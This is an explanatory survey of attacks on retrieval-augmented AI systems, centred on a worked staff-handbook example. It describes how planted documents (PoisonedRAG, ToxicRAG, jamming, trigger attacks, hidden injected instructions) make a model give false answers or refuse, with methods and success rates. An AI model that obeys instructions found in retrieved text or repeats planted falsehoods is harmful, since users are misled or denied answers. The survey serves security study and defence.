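# Testing retrieval-augmented AI systems: attacks on retrieval and checks of answers against sources

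## How a retrieval system answers a question, and where it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents relevant to a question in a document store, and a large language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. Without retrieval, the model relies only on what it learned in training, which stops at a cut-off date and excludes private files. When a question falls outside that knowledge, the model may write something plausible but false, an error researchers call hallucination. Retrieval gives the model current or private text and gives the reader a source to check. Uses include enterprise search, legal assistance and biomedical analysis.

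A research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020, according to Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?*, trace the idea to the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference, which ran from 1999 to 2007. Entrants had to return a short piece of text containing the answer, rather than the ranked list of documents required in earlier search contests. Many of their systems already analysed the question, retrieved passages, extracted candidate answers and checked them against the evidence.

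### From document to answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions from the staff handbook. An employee asks how many unused holiday days she can carry into next year. The company's limit is five.

Most of the work happens before she asks her question. The operator collects the documents, here the handbook and the notices of the personnel department, into a corpus. Software cuts them into chunks, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves. Chunk size is a compromise, because a large chunk buries the relevant sentence among others and a small one may separate a rule from its exceptions. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. An index stores the vectors.

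When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores every chunk against it and returns the best few, the top *k*. A common score is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the chunk's vector, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question's vector is (4, 3), which has length 5.

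| Chunk | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may carry up to five unused holiday days into next year. | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
| Full-time staff have 25 days of holiday a year. | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| Send expense claims within 30 days. | (0, 5) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |

With *k* = 2, the retriever returns the first two chunks. Some systems skip the division and use the dot product, q · d, which gives 63, 56 and 15 and so ranks the chunks in the same order. The two measures can rank chunks differently, because the dot product also gives longer vectors higher scores.

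Many systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that compares the question with each retrieved chunk more closely and reorders the chunks. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia pages into chunks of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), retrieved 30 chunks per question with a keyword-based score, reranked them and passed five to the language model.

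That model, the generator, receives the operator's instructions, the question and the surviving chunks as one continuous text, and writes the answer. Systems add citations in different ways. Some write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. Others retrieve documents first, write an answer without citations, and then run a second search to add them. In a third design, the model writes the citations as it writes the answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that in the first two designs the citations cannot record how the system produced the answer, because they are added afterwards.

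### Systems that search more than once

By 2026 this single pass is the simple case. Early pipelines typically retrieved once, using the question as the user typed it, according to *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrievers for search agents. In newer systems the model can look at the results and search again. The instructions printed in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) let the model choose at each step between answering and calling the retriever again with a rewritten query, up to a maximum number of steps. The web agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) have one tool that returns up to ten search results with short extracts and another that opens a whole page and condenses it for a stated goal. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent splits the question, several search agents work on the parts in parallel, and a final agent merges their findings, resolves contradictions and writes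 the cited answer.

A handbook assistant of this kind might find the carry-over rule, follow a reference to a separate agreement for part-time staff and search that agreement for exceptions. It would answer harder questions than the single pass can, but it would also read more text from more places, and each page could affect the next search. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe such an agent as a loop that, at every step, retrieves from documents, tools and its own stored notes, takes an action and saves something to memory. Hostile text that gets into the memory can change the answers to later questions as well as the answer to the question that first retrieved it.

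### Who can write, who can read, and what an attacker wants

The operator of a RAG system chooses the retriever, the generator and the instructions. In the threat model of *DenialRAG* (2026), the operator does not have the same control over the corpus, which takes in material from editors, indexers, third parties and the company's own staff. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, add customer feedback, network logs, reviews and social media as other routes into the corpus. OWASP, a software-security organisation, also names unverified data providers in its risk catalogue entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, and notes that bad data can get in by accident.

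Published attacks therefore often assume an attacker who can add documents but cannot read or delete other people's. Assumptions about the software vary more. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, such as questions and answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect a component's inner workings, such as the retriever's parameters. Shafran and colleagues object that white-box assumptions exclude many realistic threats. Tran and colleagues consider them realistic where the operator uses an openly published model, since the attacker can download the same one. Both points can hold, depending on the component. For example, a company may run a public retriever with a generator that nobody outside the vendor has seen. Knowing the documents is a separate advantage from having access to the software. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, combine these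 two kinds of knowledge to define four types of attacker, from an outsider who knows nothing to an insider who knows both the system and its files.

A retrieval system can also reveal information to people who shouldn't have it. Every employee can question the handbook assistant. If the operator has also indexed salary reviews, the retriever may fetch a chunk that the person asking isn't allowed to open, and the generator may quote it. For this reason, OWASP recommends data stores that apply each user's permissions. Even the fact that a document is in the index can be confidential. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose replies might let an outsider infer that the index contains a particular diagnosis, and so learn something about a named patient.

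An attacker may want the system to give a particular wrong answer, such as that staff can carry over fifteen days. PoisonedRAG is an attack of this kind. An attacker may instead want the system to refuse to answer. Shafran and colleagues call this jamming and imagine a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Such a refusal is hard to notice because language models often decline to answer for lack of information or for safety reasons, and a refusal contains no statement to check. Other attackers want a slanted answer. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack on the ranking that fills the top places with documents on one side of a controversy, so that the response leans the same way. Some attackers want to obtain other people's data.

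NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by the property they damage. Attacks that cause refusals fall under availability, those that cause wrong or slanted answers under integrity, and those that steal data under privacy. A fourth category, misuse, covers attempts to get around a model's output restrictions.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted document changes an answer only if it meets two conditions, which Mu and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It must score high enough to reach the top *k*, and it must then lead the generator to give the attacker's answer. In the example above, a planted notice with the vector (8, 6) meets the first condition. Its cosine with the question is 1.00, so it takes first place and pushes the chunk on the 25-day entitlement out of the top two. (Under the dot product it would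 score 50 and not reach the top two.) The genuine carry-over rule is still retrieved, in second place, so the generator receives two conflicting limits and may not use the false one.

An attacker can clear the second hurdle in two ways. The first is to plant false information, such as a notice that gives the carry-over limit as fifteen days and otherwise looks like any other notice. The second is to plant an instruction to the model, perhaps invisible to human readers, that directs it to do something other than answer the question, such as sending the employee to an outside website. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this technique indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who never talks to the model, leaves the instruction in data that the system is likely to retrieve, and the model follows it as if its user had given it.

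Prompt injection works because, as NIST explains, a language model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. NIST compares this flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that RAG increases the risk by automatically inserting retrieved documents into the prompt, where the model may treat them as trusted context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, which has a separate entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

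Authors disagree on what counts as indirect prompt injection. Shafran and colleagues include all poisoning of RAG systems, while Tran and colleagues distinguish misleading evidence from text that carries instructions. The narrower usage is more helpful for testing, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a false sentence about holidays. Below, "indirect prompt injection" always means hidden instructions.

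### Faithfulness, correctness and source use

Checks of answers against sources test for a different failure, in which the assistant misreports good documents. They usually break an answer into claims, which are single statements that a reader could verify. An answer is faithful if the retrieved or cited text supports its claims, whether or not that text is true. It is correct if its claims are true, whatever the sources contain. For the employee's question, where the true limit is five days, an answer can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

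| Answer | Cited text | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Handbook rule with a limit of five | Yes | Yes |
| Fifteen days | Planted notice with a limit of fifteen | Yes | No |
| Five days | Chunk on the 25-day entitlement | No | Yes |
| Ten days | Handbook rule with a limit of five | No | No |

In the second row, the assistant did what it was designed to do but repeated a falsehood. An outdated handbook would have the same effect without an attacker. The third answer happens to be true, but an employee who follows the citation will find nothing about carrying days over, so she has no way to tell whether the answer is true.

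A third property is source use, meaning whether the cited passage influenced the answer. In the first row, five days may be a common limit in the model's training data, so the model could have produced the figure without the handbook and then cited a chunk that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Their example is a model that already has Berlin stored as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used the chunk, so comparing the answer with the source cannot distinguish the two cases. An experiment might distinguish them by changing "five" to "seven" in the chunk, asking again, and checking whether the answer changes to match. A chunk can also influence an answer without supporting it. If the model arrived at five by taking a fifth of the 25-day entitlement, it used the chunk in the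 third row, which still does not support the answer.

Papers define "faithfulness" differently. Many use it to mean that the text supports a statement. Wallat and colleagues call that "citation correctness" and reserve "citation faithfulness" for cases where the cited text both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. From here on, faithfulness means that the text supports the statement, correctness means that the statement is true, and source use means that the text influenced the statement.

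These definitions explain why attack tests and source checks cannot replace each other. A source check would pass the planted claim of fifteen days, because the cited notice fully supports it. It would find nothing to mark in a refusal. A slanted answer can also pass if all its claims are supported, even though the other side's documents are missing. An answer that quotes a colleague's salary exactly and cites it properly is faithful and correct, but it breaches privacy. Attack tests measure how often attacks succeed on the questions the tester chose, so a system that resisted every planted document could still regularly misquote the genuine handbook.

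Researchers study both kinds of failure with methods that establish different things. In laboratory experiments, they plant documents in a public corpus and count how often the system gives the attacker's answer. In more realistic trials, they repeat this on pipelines with the rerankers, filters and mixed documents of a working product. When they test defences, they measure how many attacks a safeguard stops and how much harmless material it blocks. Flaws that security researchers have disclosed in deployed products prove that an attack was possible outside the laboratory, but not how often such attacks succeed. To check answers against sources, human auditors read the cited pages, and automated checkers attempt the same at scale, using scores such as citation recall and citation precision. In causal experiments, researchers alter a source to find out whether the model used it. They also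 measure bias in what a system retrieves and answers, with or without an attacker, and repeat assessments because a result may no longer hold once the operator changes the model or the corpus.

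## Laboratory experiments that plant documents in the corpus

Most research on planted documents uses the same design. Researchers build a RAG system on a public collection of documents that comes with questions. They pick some of the questions, often 100, and choose a wrong answer for each. Then they add a few documents of their own to the corpus, ask the questions, and count how often the system gives the chosen wrong answer. The attack success rate is that count divided by the number of questions.

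Three collections appear in most of the papers. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia. HotpotQA also draws on Wikipedia, but its questions require facts from more than one article. MS MARCO pairs questions with web pages found through Microsoft's Bing. Because the collections are public and the right answers are known, one team can rerun another's attack and compare results.

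### Passages that win the search

The design grew out of work on search alone. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to write passages that a retriever would return for many different questions, including questions the attacker had never seen. Earlier attacks had mostly edited a passage to change its rank for one question or a small group. The new goal was to find the passage *a* with the highest average score over a set of *n* training questions:

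maximise over a: (1/n) × Σᵢ (qᵢ · a)

Here qᵢ is the vector of one question and a is the vector of the passage. The holiday example shows how one passage can rank first in more than one search. Suppose one employee's question has the vector (4, 3) and another's has (3, 4). The best genuine chunks, at (12, 5) and (5, 12), each score 63 with the question they answer. A planted passage at (10, 10) scores 70 with both questions, so it ranks first in both searches.

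To find such passages, the team used HotFlip, a technique that uses a model's gradients to estimate how replacing one token with another would change the model's output. They started from a random passage in the corpus, picked a token, swapped in the replacement with the best estimated score, and repeated this 5,000 times. To make several passages, they grouped similar training questions and optimised one passage for each group.

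When one 50-token passage was planted in the corpus, the retriever Contriever returned it among the top 20 results for 84.2% of the test questions from Natural Questions. Ten passages raised the figure to 98.1%. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were more resistant. For DPR trained on Natural Questions, ten planted passages appeared in the top 20 for only 3.8% of the questions. With 500 passages, however, the figure was at least half for every retriever in the main experiment. Passages optimised on Natural Questions also worked in other subject areas, including a financial collection, where 50 of them appeared in the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions.

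However, the planted documents rarely worked on retrievers other than the one they were made for. Even when they were made for one version of Contriever and tested on another, they succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and BM25, a standard keyword-based score, never returned them. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the retriever that the system uses. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the method also assumes access to a complete training set of questions.

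Zhong and colleagues measured how often their passages appeared in search results, but did not have a language model write answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, later planted passages of this kind in a complete RAG system. The passages filled 99% of the places in the top five on Natural Questions, yet the system gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. HotFlip had optimised the passages only for similarity to the questions, so they were strings of words that made no false claim for the generator to repeat. Zhong and colleagues had also tried passages that began with a fixed conspiracy slogan. Ten of these appeared in the search results for 59.6% of the questions, but the slogan did not answer the questions.

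### PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG adds the missing part, a false answer to the question. The attacker chooses target questions and a target answer for each, and can add a few texts per question to the corpus, but cannot read the corpus or query the system's language model. In the paper's main example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer is Tim Cook instead of Sam Altman. Zou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem:

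maximise over G: (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

The expression is the attack success rate over M target questions, where Qᵢ is one of the questions and Rᵢ is its target answer. D is the clean corpus, G is the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G) is the set of *k* texts that the retriever returns from the two combined. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the generator gives the target answer and 0 if it doesn't.

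An attacker without access to the generator can't solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues replace it with the retrieval and generation conditions described earlier. They test the generation condition by giving a model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed among others.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is very similar to it but contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each planted text P from two parts, S followed by I, written P = S ⊕ I.

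Part I contains the false claim. The attacker asks a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, for a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer. In the example, the passage states that Tim Cook joined OpenAI as its CEO in 2024. If a model that reads only this passage doesn't answer "Tim Cook", the attacker asks for another. On average, the attacker needed fewer than three attempts to get a passage that worked.

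Part S gets the text retrieved. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply uses the target question as S, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. (The repeated question also makes the planted texts unusually easy to recognise, which can mislead tests of filters.) In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses HotFlip to improve on the question:

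S = the S′ that maximises Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

The functions f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into vectors, and Sim is the dot product or the cosine.

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection. GPT-4 proposed the wrong answers, which the researchers checked by hand. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and Contriever retrieved five. On Natural Questions, with 2,681,468 clean texts in the corpus, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. It succeeded on 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS MARCO, which have larger corpora. The other generators were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna, all now old. Across all eight models, success on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%.

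Access to the retriever barely helped the attacker. With PaLM 2, the white-box version matched the black-box version's 97% success rate on Natural Questions and did slightly worse on the other two collections. Unlike the passages of Zhong and colleagues, the black-box texts also worked against other retrievers, with success rates of 96% and 95% on the two alternatives tested with Natural Questions. Keeping the choice of retriever secret would therefore do little to stop this attack.

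The scoring could overstate the attack's success because it counted any answer that contained the target answer. A response that mentioned Tim Cook only to reject him would have counted. To check the rule, the researchers read the responses of five models themselves. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, they counted 92% as successes, compared with 97% under the automatic rule. For PaLM 2, they counted 98%, one point more than the automatic rule. These differences are too small to change the conclusion.

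The comparison attacks in the same paper show why both parts of the text matter. Each row below gives the result of planting five texts per question in the Natural Questions corpus, with PaLM 2 as the generator.

| Planted text | Share of the top five places taken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Passages in the style of Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
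| An instruction to give the target answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false claim | 96% | 97% |

Planted documents that contain only the question are retrieved but mislead the generator on almost no questions, while those that contain only the false claim mislead the generator but take only about half of the places in the retrieved results. On HotpotQA, however, the false claim alone took 99% of the places and succeeded on every question, because a false claim that already resembles the question can be retrieved without the question in front of it.

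The table also shows a weakness in the test. With five planted texts and five places, the full attack took 96% of the places, so the generator received hardly any genuine evidence. The headline figure therefore mostly measures what a model answers when nearly all the text it is given is false. When Zou and colleagues raised *k* above five, genuine texts entered the prompt and the attack succeeded less often. With 50 retrieved texts, only about a tenth of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

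The attack also worked on more elaborate systems. Self-RAG and CRAG assess retrieved text before relying on it, but the black-box attack still succeeded against them on 77% and 78% of the questions from Natural Questions, respectively. Zou and colleagues explain that the planted texts are relevant to the question, so relevance checks don't filter them out. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, the attack succeeded on 72% of the questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, which are lower rates than for the basic system.

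### Refusals and trigger words

The jamming attack of Shafran and colleagues makes a system refuse to answer. The attacker plants one document for each target question, and the system retrieves five, so most of the documents passed to the generator are genuine. The attacker doesn't know which retriever or generator the system uses, but knows the exact question, can query the system, and can edit the planted document repeatedly.

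The planted document again has two parts, and the first is again the question. This made the retriever return the document for more than 97% of the target questions and never for unrelated ones. The researchers compared three methods for producing the second part. The first is a direct instruction to refuse, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection. The second is a text written by GPT-4-Turbo to bring about the refusal. The third is a trial-and-error search that starts from 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token and keeps the version that brings the system's answer closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The refusal may cite missing information, a risk of harm or a risk of misleading the user.

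Shafran and colleagues report that the search outperformed the direct instruction in many settings, even though the documents it produces contain no instruction that a filter could look for. They ran the search on small open models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Vicuna), then tested whether the documents also worked on larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers find this unsurprising because jamming exploits a model's tendency to decline requests that look unsafe.

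The number of trials the search can require limits how far the experiment's results apply to real systems. The search may run for up to 1,000 rounds and test as many as 32,000 versions of the document for a single question. The attacker would need a system that re-indexes edited documents very often and an operator who doesn't notice the traffic. The direct instruction and the text written by GPT-4-Turbo don't need such access to the target system.

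PoisonedRAG and jamming both target specific questions that the attacker chooses in advance. In a trigger attack, the planted document has no effect until a user's question contains a certain word or phrase, such as a company's name, so the attacker needs to predict only that word or phrase, not the whole question. *Phantom* (2024), by Chaudhari and colleagues, describes trigger attacks that aim to damage a reputation, leak private data, cause harmful behaviour or make the system refuse to answer.

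According to Shafran and colleagues, a Phantom document has three parts. The first makes the retriever return the document for questions that contain the trigger, the second makes a fixed output more likely, and the third is a plain instruction to produce that output. For many goals, including refusal, the instruction works without the second part. The attacker must know both the retriever and the generator, a much stronger assumption than in PoisonedRAG or jamming.

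Shafran and colleagues also describe BadRAG, an attack by Xue and colleagues that plants several handwritten documents so that together they dominate the search results. The documents contain false information or, if the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer, a statement that the context contains private information.

### Attacks that need one document

Planting five texts per question makes an attack easier for an operator to notice, and some attackers can write to the corpus only once. Several newer attacks therefore plant a single document that competes with genuine ones by explaining away the true answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks under this one-document limit.

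CorruptRAG plants text that describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version fills in a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the template. AuthChain supports the false answer with an invented chain of evidence and an appeal to authority. ToxicRAG uses a longer story in which the true answer was once accepted, invented events overturned it, and several institutions now agree on the false one. None of these attacks uses information about the target system's retriever or generator, but ToxicRAG's attacker must know the question.

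Lu and colleagues ran the attacks, along with a version of PoisonedRAG limited to one text, on 100 questions from each collection, with five documents retrieved per question. The generators were all small models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B). The table shows the range of attack success rates across the four.

| Attack, with one planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
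|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The gap between PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG on Natural Questions is too wide to be due to chance, and retrieval doesn't explain it. A planted document ranked first for 90% of the questions in the PoisonedRAG run but only 47% in the ToxicRAG run. A document's statements about the competing answer seem to matter more than its rank, as long as the generator receives the document.

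The smaller differences are much less certain. Each figure comes from one run, and the methods may have faced different samples of questions. With two samples of 100 questions, the difference between success rates of 83% and 88% is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. In a second set of ToxicRAG runs, made to compare retrievers, success on Natural Questions was 71%, compared with 88% in the main table, even though the model (Llama 3 8B), retriever and main settings were the same. That 17-point difference is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over its closest rival.

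The corpus was also tiny. PoisonedRAG was tested against 2.7 million clean texts, while Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the index was planted. In the MS MARCO test, which had 9,139 clean passages, the system retrieved at least one planted document for only 66% of the questions in the ToxicRAG run, and the attack success rate was 61–63%. Most of the failures there appear to have happened because the system retrieved no planted document. Lu and colleagues warn against reading their results as measurements on the full collections.

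### Claims spread over several documents

Other recent attacks spread the false claim across several documents so that no single one looks hostile. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) wrote five documents for each question. Four hint at the wrong answer or blur its difference from the right one, and the fifth supports it briefly and in a neutral tone. The team tested 108 combinations of collection, retriever, number of retrieved documents, database set-up and generator, and used regression to estimate how each factor changed the attack's success rate.

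Retrieving five documents instead of two raised success by about 8 percentage points, since more of the pieces then reached the generator together. In PoisonedRAG, retrieving more documents weakened the attack, but only once the number retrieved exceeded the number planted per question. Pereira and colleagues planted five documents per question and never retrieved more than five, so the two results don't conflict.

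Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered the attack's success rate by about 8 points, and poisoning that copy as well raised it by 11. Extra sources protect a system only if the attacker can't write to them. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the generator, the system refused to answer less often than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and gave the false answer more often, by about 9 points.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim between two documents, so that the model reaches it by combining them. With these two among ten retrieved documents, the attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions targets when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers, but on 46% with the older and much smaller Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better reasoning. If they are right, more capable generators could be easier to mislead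 in this way, although these two models differ in more than reasoning. For the 88% result, the attacker could try up to 25 versions per question. A single fixed version succeeded on 50%.

The same paper reran PoisonedRAG with two planted texts among ten retrieved, and the attack succeeded 32.3% of the time on Natural Questions and 76.2% on HotpotQA. Other HotpotQA experiments found success rates of 99% when planted texts could fill all five places, and between 22% and 46% with one planted document in the small corpus of Lu and colleagues. The experiments also differ in their generators and scoring, so the number of planted texts can't account for the whole difference, and a success rate is hard to interpret without these settings.

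The newest generators tested for these figures date from 2025 and include gpt-oss-120b and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, on which InceptionRAG succeeded for 83.6% of the Natural Questions targets. Larger and newer models have had mixed results so far, which gives no reason to assume that models released in 2026 resist planted documents and no basis for estimating how often they fail.

### From a success rate to a risk

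Laboratory experiments can show that a planted text caused a system's answer to change, because researchers can ask the same question before and after planting it and keep everything else the same. Zou and colleagues also planted the question and the false claim separately, so they could identify which part of the text affected which stage of the system.

A user's risk depends on more than the attack success rate. For one planted text, it is roughly

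chance of a false answer = chance that the text enters the corpus × chance that the user asks a target question × attack success rate

The experiments set the first two factors to 1. If only one planted text in ten survived until the operator indexed the corpus, a 97% success rate would become a risk of less than 10%, even for users who ask exactly the question the attack targets. For public sources, the first factor is certainly above zero. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but an attacker interested in one subject needs to edit a particular page. For a company's private files, the first factor depends on who can write to them, which can't be learned from a public collection.

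The second factor includes the wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of those from Natural Questions, down from 97%, so an attacker needs to guess the subject of a question but not its exact words. Users who ask about something else are largely safe. In the black-box test, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed.

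The success rate may also differ in a working product. RAG Security Bench, a comparison of 13 attacks, is one attempt to measure them under more realistic conditions. The experiments are further limited by their questions, nearly all of which have one short correct answer so that a program can score the results. Attacks that shift opinions need a different measure. A user can check the name of a chief executive in seconds, but may have no such way to check a recommendation about which product to buy.

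## Attack tests on pipelines built like real ones

Most lab experiments with planted documents use short texts that fit into one chunk, questions worded as the attacker expected, and a corpus in which few passages give the correct answer. A working product may differ in all these ways. When researchers make their test systems more like real ones, older attacks often succeed much less, although part of the drop comes from how they set up the comparison.

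### Competition from correct documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG Security Bench, which compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same rules. Its 15 datasets are five public collections and two enlarged versions of each. In the default system, Contriever retrieves five texts by cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. Each attack has 100 target questions.

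GPT-4o-mini wrote extra texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, five per question for the medium enlargement and 30 for the large one. The table shows the attack success rates of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as outdated.

| Attack | Collection | Original corpus | Five correct texts added per question | Thirty added |
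|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG | HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG | MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The added texts displaced some of the planted ones. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the top five retrieved texts fell from 96% to 48% in the medium version. CorruptRAG's share there was only 40%, yet it misled the generator on half the questions. Planted texts that explain away the true answer seem to stay more effective alongside competing texts than those that only assert a false answer. Retrieving more texts did little to weaken most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant.

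Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest that operators could protect a system by adding relevant text to its corpus. Their test probably exaggerates the benefit. They put the target question at the start of every added text, which is how PoisonedRAG gets its own texts retrieved, but few ordinary documents other than FAQ pages open with a user's exact question. The researchers also knew which 100 questions the attacker would target, which an operator wouldn't know. Repetition may protect a company's holiday limit if it appears in the handbook, a notice and a help page, but a rule that appears only once has no such protection.

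### Why the same attack scored 62% and 97%

Zou and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for black-box PoisonedRAG on the original Natural Questions corpus, but the rate in RAG Security Bench was 62%. The planted texts took 96% of the top five places in both experiments, so retrieval doesn't explain the gap.

The two studies used different language models. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the false passages and PaLM 2 to answer the questions. PaLM 2 was no longer available to Zhang, Xin and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini for both tasks. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a passage that worked, even after the maximum number of attempts. When they had GPT-4 write the passages and kept GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions, the success rate rose to 79%. It reached 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the passages.

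The target questions and the scoring also differed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues drew a new sample of questions and dropped any that the system answered with the attacker's answer before the attack. They asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response matched the target answer, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained it as a success.

Comparing results with GPT-4 in both jobs removes much of the difference in models. Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured 80% in that set-up, while Zou and colleagues had reported 97% for GPT-4. Looser scoring may account for about five of the 17 points between them, because Zou and colleagues counted only 92% when they read GPT-4's responses themselves. Nobody has varied the questions and the scoring separately, so the rest could come from the questions, the prompts or changes to GPT-4 between the experiments.

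### How chunking and reranking weaken a planted text

Suppose an attacker plants a notice in the handbook assistant's corpus. The notice repeats the employee's question about unused holiday days, mentions a policy review, and then gives a false limit of fifteen in its last sentence. If the software splits the notice just before that sentence, the first chunk contains the question but no answer, and the second contains the false limit but may not mention holidays. The retriever will probably return the first chunk, which is harmless, and may miss the second.

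A reranker can remove the first chunk as well. A chunk can score well with the retriever just by repeating the question, but a typical reranker reads the question and the chunk together and gives higher scores to passages that answer the question. If the operator passes only the top few chunks to the generator, a chunk that repeats the question without answering it is likely to be left out.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure the damage from splitting with a signal retention rate:

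signal retention rate = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

Here D is the planted document, q is the question, s is the retriever's score, and the maximum is over all chunks c of D. If the whole notice scores 0.90 and its two chunks score 0.54 and 0.36, the rate is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Nie and colleagues treat 0.70 as the level at which rerankers reliably keep a chunk, so this notice would probably fail.

With chunks of 128 characters, the median rate was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG and 0.807 for CRCP, the researchers' own attack. CRCP starts with a passage written by GPT-4o, then changes words to raise its retriever and reranker scores, keep each part coherent, and reduce the effect of moving the chunk boundaries. The attacker needs either open models similar to the target's or access to the reranker's scores. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% with a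 retriever alone to 13% with chunking and reranking, while CRCP's stayed at about 92%.

The PoisonedRAG figures are hard to reconcile with the attack's design. Each of its texts consists of the question and about 30 words, which would fit easily into a 512-character chunk. An unsplit text has a retention rate of 1, but the results imply a median of only about 0.7 at that size. The texts must therefore have been part of longer documents, and Nie and colleagues don't describe how they inserted them. Even then, the chunk containing the target question should often score at least as well as the whole document, because it contains less unrelated text. A median of 0.319 suggests that the baseline texts had lost much of what made them easy to retrieve.

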